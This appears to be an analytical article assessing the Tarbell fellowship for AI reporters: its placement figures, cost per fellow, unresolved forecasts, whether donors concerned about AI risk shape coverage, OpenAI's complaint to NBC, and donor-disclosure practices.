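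The job figure is closer to a result of the 2023 grant. Tarbell reported that 42% of full-time alumni had moved into journalism roles at leading outlets. It did not give the number of people, but the 2025 fellows had not yet finished, which leaves five full-time fellows from the pilot and seven from 2024. Five out of 12 is 42%, and no other group size below 19 gives that percentage. The 42% therefore very probably represents five people, and one more hire would have raised it to 50%.

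Tarbell did not define "leading outlets", and the jobs did not have to involve AI. It left out alumni who were freelancing, had taken jobs outside journalism or had stayed at their host newsroom on a 12-month extension that Tarbell paid for. Leaving out those on extensions was cautious, since they were working as reporters. But on its donation page, Tarbell dropped the word "full-time" and applied the 42% to all alumni. If those alumni included the two unidentified pilot fellows and neither had found such a job, the true figure would be 36%.

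A bigger problem is that nobody knows how the fellows would have done without the fellowship. It was very selective, and some of them would surely have found work anyway. The most useful comparison would be with finalists who narrowly missed a place. If 10% of them had similar jobs a year later, the fellowship would look valuable, but if 40% did, it would seem to have made little difference. Tarbell presumably still has their names and could ask them.

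Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who publishes a yearly guide to non-profits, raised the same doubt in a review that Trace reproduces. He wrote in November 2025 that he was not sure "if people trying to do this even need fellowships", and added that he had no trouble finding technology reporting. He still thought the money per person was small and would have been happy to see Tarbell get more. Tarbell argues that particular kinds of reporting are scarce, because technology desks favour product releases and funding deals and can't spare people for long investigations or to cover policy in China. That seems plausible, and the case for more AI reporters was probably stronger in 2023, when Open Philanthropy made the grant, than two years later.

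Tarbell has set targets for the number of stories it supports but has not published a count. Its donation page lists 12 stories, including TIME's "Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI", which appears to be Henshall's March 2024 report. If he was the fellow whose extension the 2023 grant covered, this is one of the few articles that readers can tentatively connect to the grant. Even a full count would overstate the fellowship's effect, because host newsrooms would have assigned some of the stories to their own staff without the fellowship.

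The best evidence on accuracy comes from Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In a comment on Tarbell's Manifund appeal, he wrote that several fellows had interviewed him, that they had read the relevant paper, and that their articles contained far fewer factual errors than he was used to. He added that their questions were critical and that he did not mean they shared his opinions. Hobbhahn is well placed to spot mistakes about his own research, but he was a source for the stories he praised and recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell in the same comment. A firmer test would be for an outside fact-checker to review a mixed set of articles by fellows and other reporters on the same desks, with the names removed.

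### What one fellow cost

Tarbell planned to support five fellows in 2024 with stipends of up to $50,000 each, or at most $250,000 in total. The table compares this maximum with the two amounts Open Philanthropy has listed for its grant.

| Calculation | Grant of $575,000 | Grant of $999,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Five stipends as a share of the grant | 43% | 25% |
| Money left after five stipends | $325,000 | $749,000 |
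| Grant divided by the five planned fellows | $115,000 | $199,800 |
| Grant divided by the seven actual fellows | $82,000 | $143,000 |

The last two rows are misleading measures of cost because they don't account for the general support and the extension that Good Ventures lists among the grant's purposes. If half of the $999,000 went to those two purposes, the cost for each of the seven fellows would fall from $143,000 to about $71,000.

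The calculation can also understate the cost, because it leaves out whatever other donors gave towards the $405,000 that Tarbell still needed for 2024. Counting only the stipends would understate it as well, because the programme also had to pay for the AI course, the fortnight in Oxford and the staff who found placements.

A fair estimate of the cost per fellow would divide the total spent on one cohort, from all donors, by the number of fellows who finished. Tarbell has not published that total, so it is hard to assess the concern of Marcus Abramovitch, the Manifund donor who objected to its matching campaigns. He donated despite thinking that Tarbell wanted to grow extremely quickly and had not been very cost-effective, though he admitted that he had not done many calculations.

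### Two forecasts from the 2024 application

Tarbell made two forecasts in its application for 2024 funding. The first was a 60% chance that at least one of the five 2024 fellows would be covering AI at a major newsroom in five years. Tarbell defined a major newsroom as one with more than five million monthly readers. The five-year period ends around the end of 2028 if counted from the application, or in 2030 if counted from the end of the placements.

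Nobody can resolve the forecast yet, but the early signs are good. Tharin Pillay, who was very probably in the 2024 cohort, was still writing for TIME in June 2026, almost entirely about AI. The forecast does not require the newsroom to pay the reporter's salary, so a fellow on a long extension would count.

Tarbell wrote "1/5 fellows (or more)", which could mean at least one person or at least a fifth of the group. These are the same in a cohort of five, but in a cohort of seven the second reading requires two people. If each of the seven fellows independently has the one-in-six chance that the original forecast implies, the probability of meeting the threshold is about 72% on the first reading and 33% on the second. Tarbell should decide which it meant before the date arrives.

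The second forecast concerned Tarbell Voices, a planned six-month pilot for 10 to 20 journalists and experts. Tarbell gave a 70% chance that the group would publish at least three articles in major outlets during the programme. Three was a modest goal, since each participant was to write an article a month, or 60 to 120 in total.

The pilot was due to end in September 2024, so if it ran, Tarbell could now check this forecast, but it does not seem to have published a result. Tarbell had asked for $32,000 for Voices and suggested that ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, might want to fund it. Civic Tech Field Guide lists ACX Grants as a 2024 donor, so Voices may well have gone ahead. By September 2025, Voices was not among Tarbell's four main programmes.

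### Whether donors shape the coverage

In November 2025, the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, made the main objection to the fellowship, arguing that donors who worry about AI are paying reporters whose stories amplify that worry. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most common subjects.

The review is weak evidence of influence because the Examiner gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat. Several of the subjects it listed, such as cheating, biased models and the energy use of data centres, are common in technology reporting and are not special concerns of effective altruism. The Examiner also acknowledged that some of the stories were positive and that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives editors their own reason to run negative stories.

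Donors could still influence coverage without contacting a reporter, for example through the choice of fellows. The Examiner quoted Tarbell's claim to select for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But in its call for 2025 applicants, Tarbell wrote that its ideal candidates "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence", which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Many people with such concerns can report fairly, and in the 2023 criteria Cillian_ had asked for people who wanted the truth even when it conflicted with their beliefs. Still, a good reporter who thought the risks were exaggerated could reasonably have taken the 2025 notice as a sign not to apply. Host newsrooms now interview candidates before Tarbell makes its final choice, which gives editors a chance to reject anyone they think has an agenda.

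The training could have a similar effect. Tarbell's course covers the technical basics and governance of AI, which any reporter on the beat needs. But in its 2025 appeal, Tarbell listed journalists' scepticism about transformative AI and its risks among the reasons newsrooms fail to cover AI with enough urgency, and it attributed that scepticism largely to journalists not having studied the evidence. Tarbell therefore seems to expect that reporters who learn more will worry more. That may be true, but it makes the reading list important. An editor considering a fellow should ask to see the list and check whether it includes serious critics of the risk arguments.

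The donors' strongest influence is probably on the choice of subject. In 2023 Crosson wrote that the fellowship would create a community of journalists who could "focus the collective conversation on the most important risks from AI". Tarbell can pursue that aim by paying for more reporters to cover AI, without interfering in any article. Free reporters can change the balance of a newsroom even if they are all impartial. The Examiner pointed out that NBC News took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs.

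Tarbell's current priorities are broader than its 2023 aim. Roush's list of subjects for its $10 million fund includes the benefits AI could bring, its effect on jobs, accountability reporting on the leading AI companies, and investigations of lobbying. Tarbell still chooses the subjects and the recipients, but a newsroom with an optimistic view of AI could now make a reasonable case for a grant.

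There is much less reason to think that donors or Tarbell control what fellows write. In Tani (2025), *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Crosson said that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that fellows work under the newsroom's own editors, but would not discuss the matter on the record. Coefficient Giving's director of communications, Naina Bajekal, said the organization was not involved in coverage decisions. Even the Examiner reported that fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as others. Neither Tani nor the Examiner gave an example of Tarbell or a donor changing an article.

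Under the planned Voices programme, by contrast, Tarbell intended to edit participants' articles itself and help pitch them to major outlets, so its staff would have had a direct say in the text. Fellows also have a financial reason to stay on good terms with Tarbell, because it can fund an extension when a placement ends. A newsroom editor can control what a fellow publishes, but may never hear about a story the fellow decided not to pitch.

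### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

Only one complaint by an AI company has become public. It concerns NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (October 2025), which reported that at least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas in its legal fight with Elon Musk. The organisations regarded the subpoenas as intimidation. A Tarbell fellow wrote the article, and one of the groups in it, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on AI risk and had given money to Tarbell.

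OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter but, according to Tani, did not object to the reporting itself. NBC then added a note to the article about the connection. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani, and Crosson accused the company of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it.

OpenAI's complaint gives no reason to doubt the facts in the article, but readers should have known from the start that one of the organisations accusing OpenAI also helped fund the reporter's salary. According to Trace, the institute contributed $150,000, or about 1% of the money Trace records for Tarbell. The small share makes it less likely that the institute influenced the story, but readers still needed to know about the funding.

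Tani, Semafor's media editor, thought the fellows had produced real scoops, some positive about AI and others critical of both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. The criticism of Anthropic is useful evidence because Open Philanthropy had ties to that company. Tani still advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view on the subject. Semafor itself took a fellow in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the person's work. Tani did not give the reason.

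The dispute does not seem to have deterred newsrooms. By October 2026 the Tarbell Center listed NPR, CBS News, CNBC, USA Today and Scientific American among its partners, none of which appeared in its earlier lists of hosts. Coverage of the new fund that month raised the question of independence again but reported no new complaint or case of interference. Tani again described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement. Abu-Fadel reported that Kevin Roose said Tarbell had not interfered when it worked with Platformer, the newsletter of his co-host Casey Newton. Roose has an interest in saying so, because their show received one of the fund's first grants. Abu-Fadel also noted that OpenAI pays for its own journalism programmes, so editors who turn to AI companies for help will face the same question of independence.

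### What newsrooms and funders can check

A newsroom should first make sure its agreement with Tarbell gives it full control of the work. The American Press Institute advises news organisations to keep editorial control and not to let funders review articles before publication. Tarbell's stated policy is consistent with this advice. Crosson describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell's work and the other between Tarbell and the newsrooms. These are promises that outsiders can't easily verify, so a newsroom is safer with the terms in its own contract.

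Donor lists are easier to check. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and refuses anonymous gifts above that amount. Proof News, a non-profit newsroom that follows the standards of the Institute for Nonprofit News, names those who give $5,000 or more a year. Hobbhahn gave exactly $10,000, so Proof News's threshold would have covered his gift, but Tarbell's rule did not require it to name him, even though fellows were interviewing him for their stories. His donation was public only because he made it through Manifund.

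Tarbell also reports some gifts in very wide bands. It puts the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the same range, $100,000 to $1 million. Readers can see who gave but can't tell how much Tarbell depends on each donor. Exact amounts would be better, and Trace has already collected many of them.

In September 2026, Tarbell returned $28,650 to Manifund, including Hobbhahn's donation, and stopped accepting money through the site. It did this out of concern for reputation, and the decision had nothing to do with pressure on reporters. Outsiders can still confirm the refusal because Tarbell announced the date, the amount and the reason.

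The most useful safeguard for readers is a disclosure on the article itself. Tarbell asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support, but practice varies. TIME mentions the fellowship on Pillay's author page but not on Henshall's or Hammer's, and readers who reach an article from a search engine may never open the author page.

Host newsrooms could copy a more precise rule from the *Editorial standards and ethics* of Transformer, Tarbell's own publication. Transformer promises to disclose the relationship whenever it reports on one of its funders or interviews somebody who works for one. Under that rule, NBC would have needed a note on the subpoena story from the beginning. The rule does not cover organisations that share a funder with Tarbell, of which there are many in AI safety because Coefficient Giving supports so much of the field. An editor can catch these cases by asking, before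 a fellow's story runs, whether any of the main sources gets money from Tarbell's largest donor.
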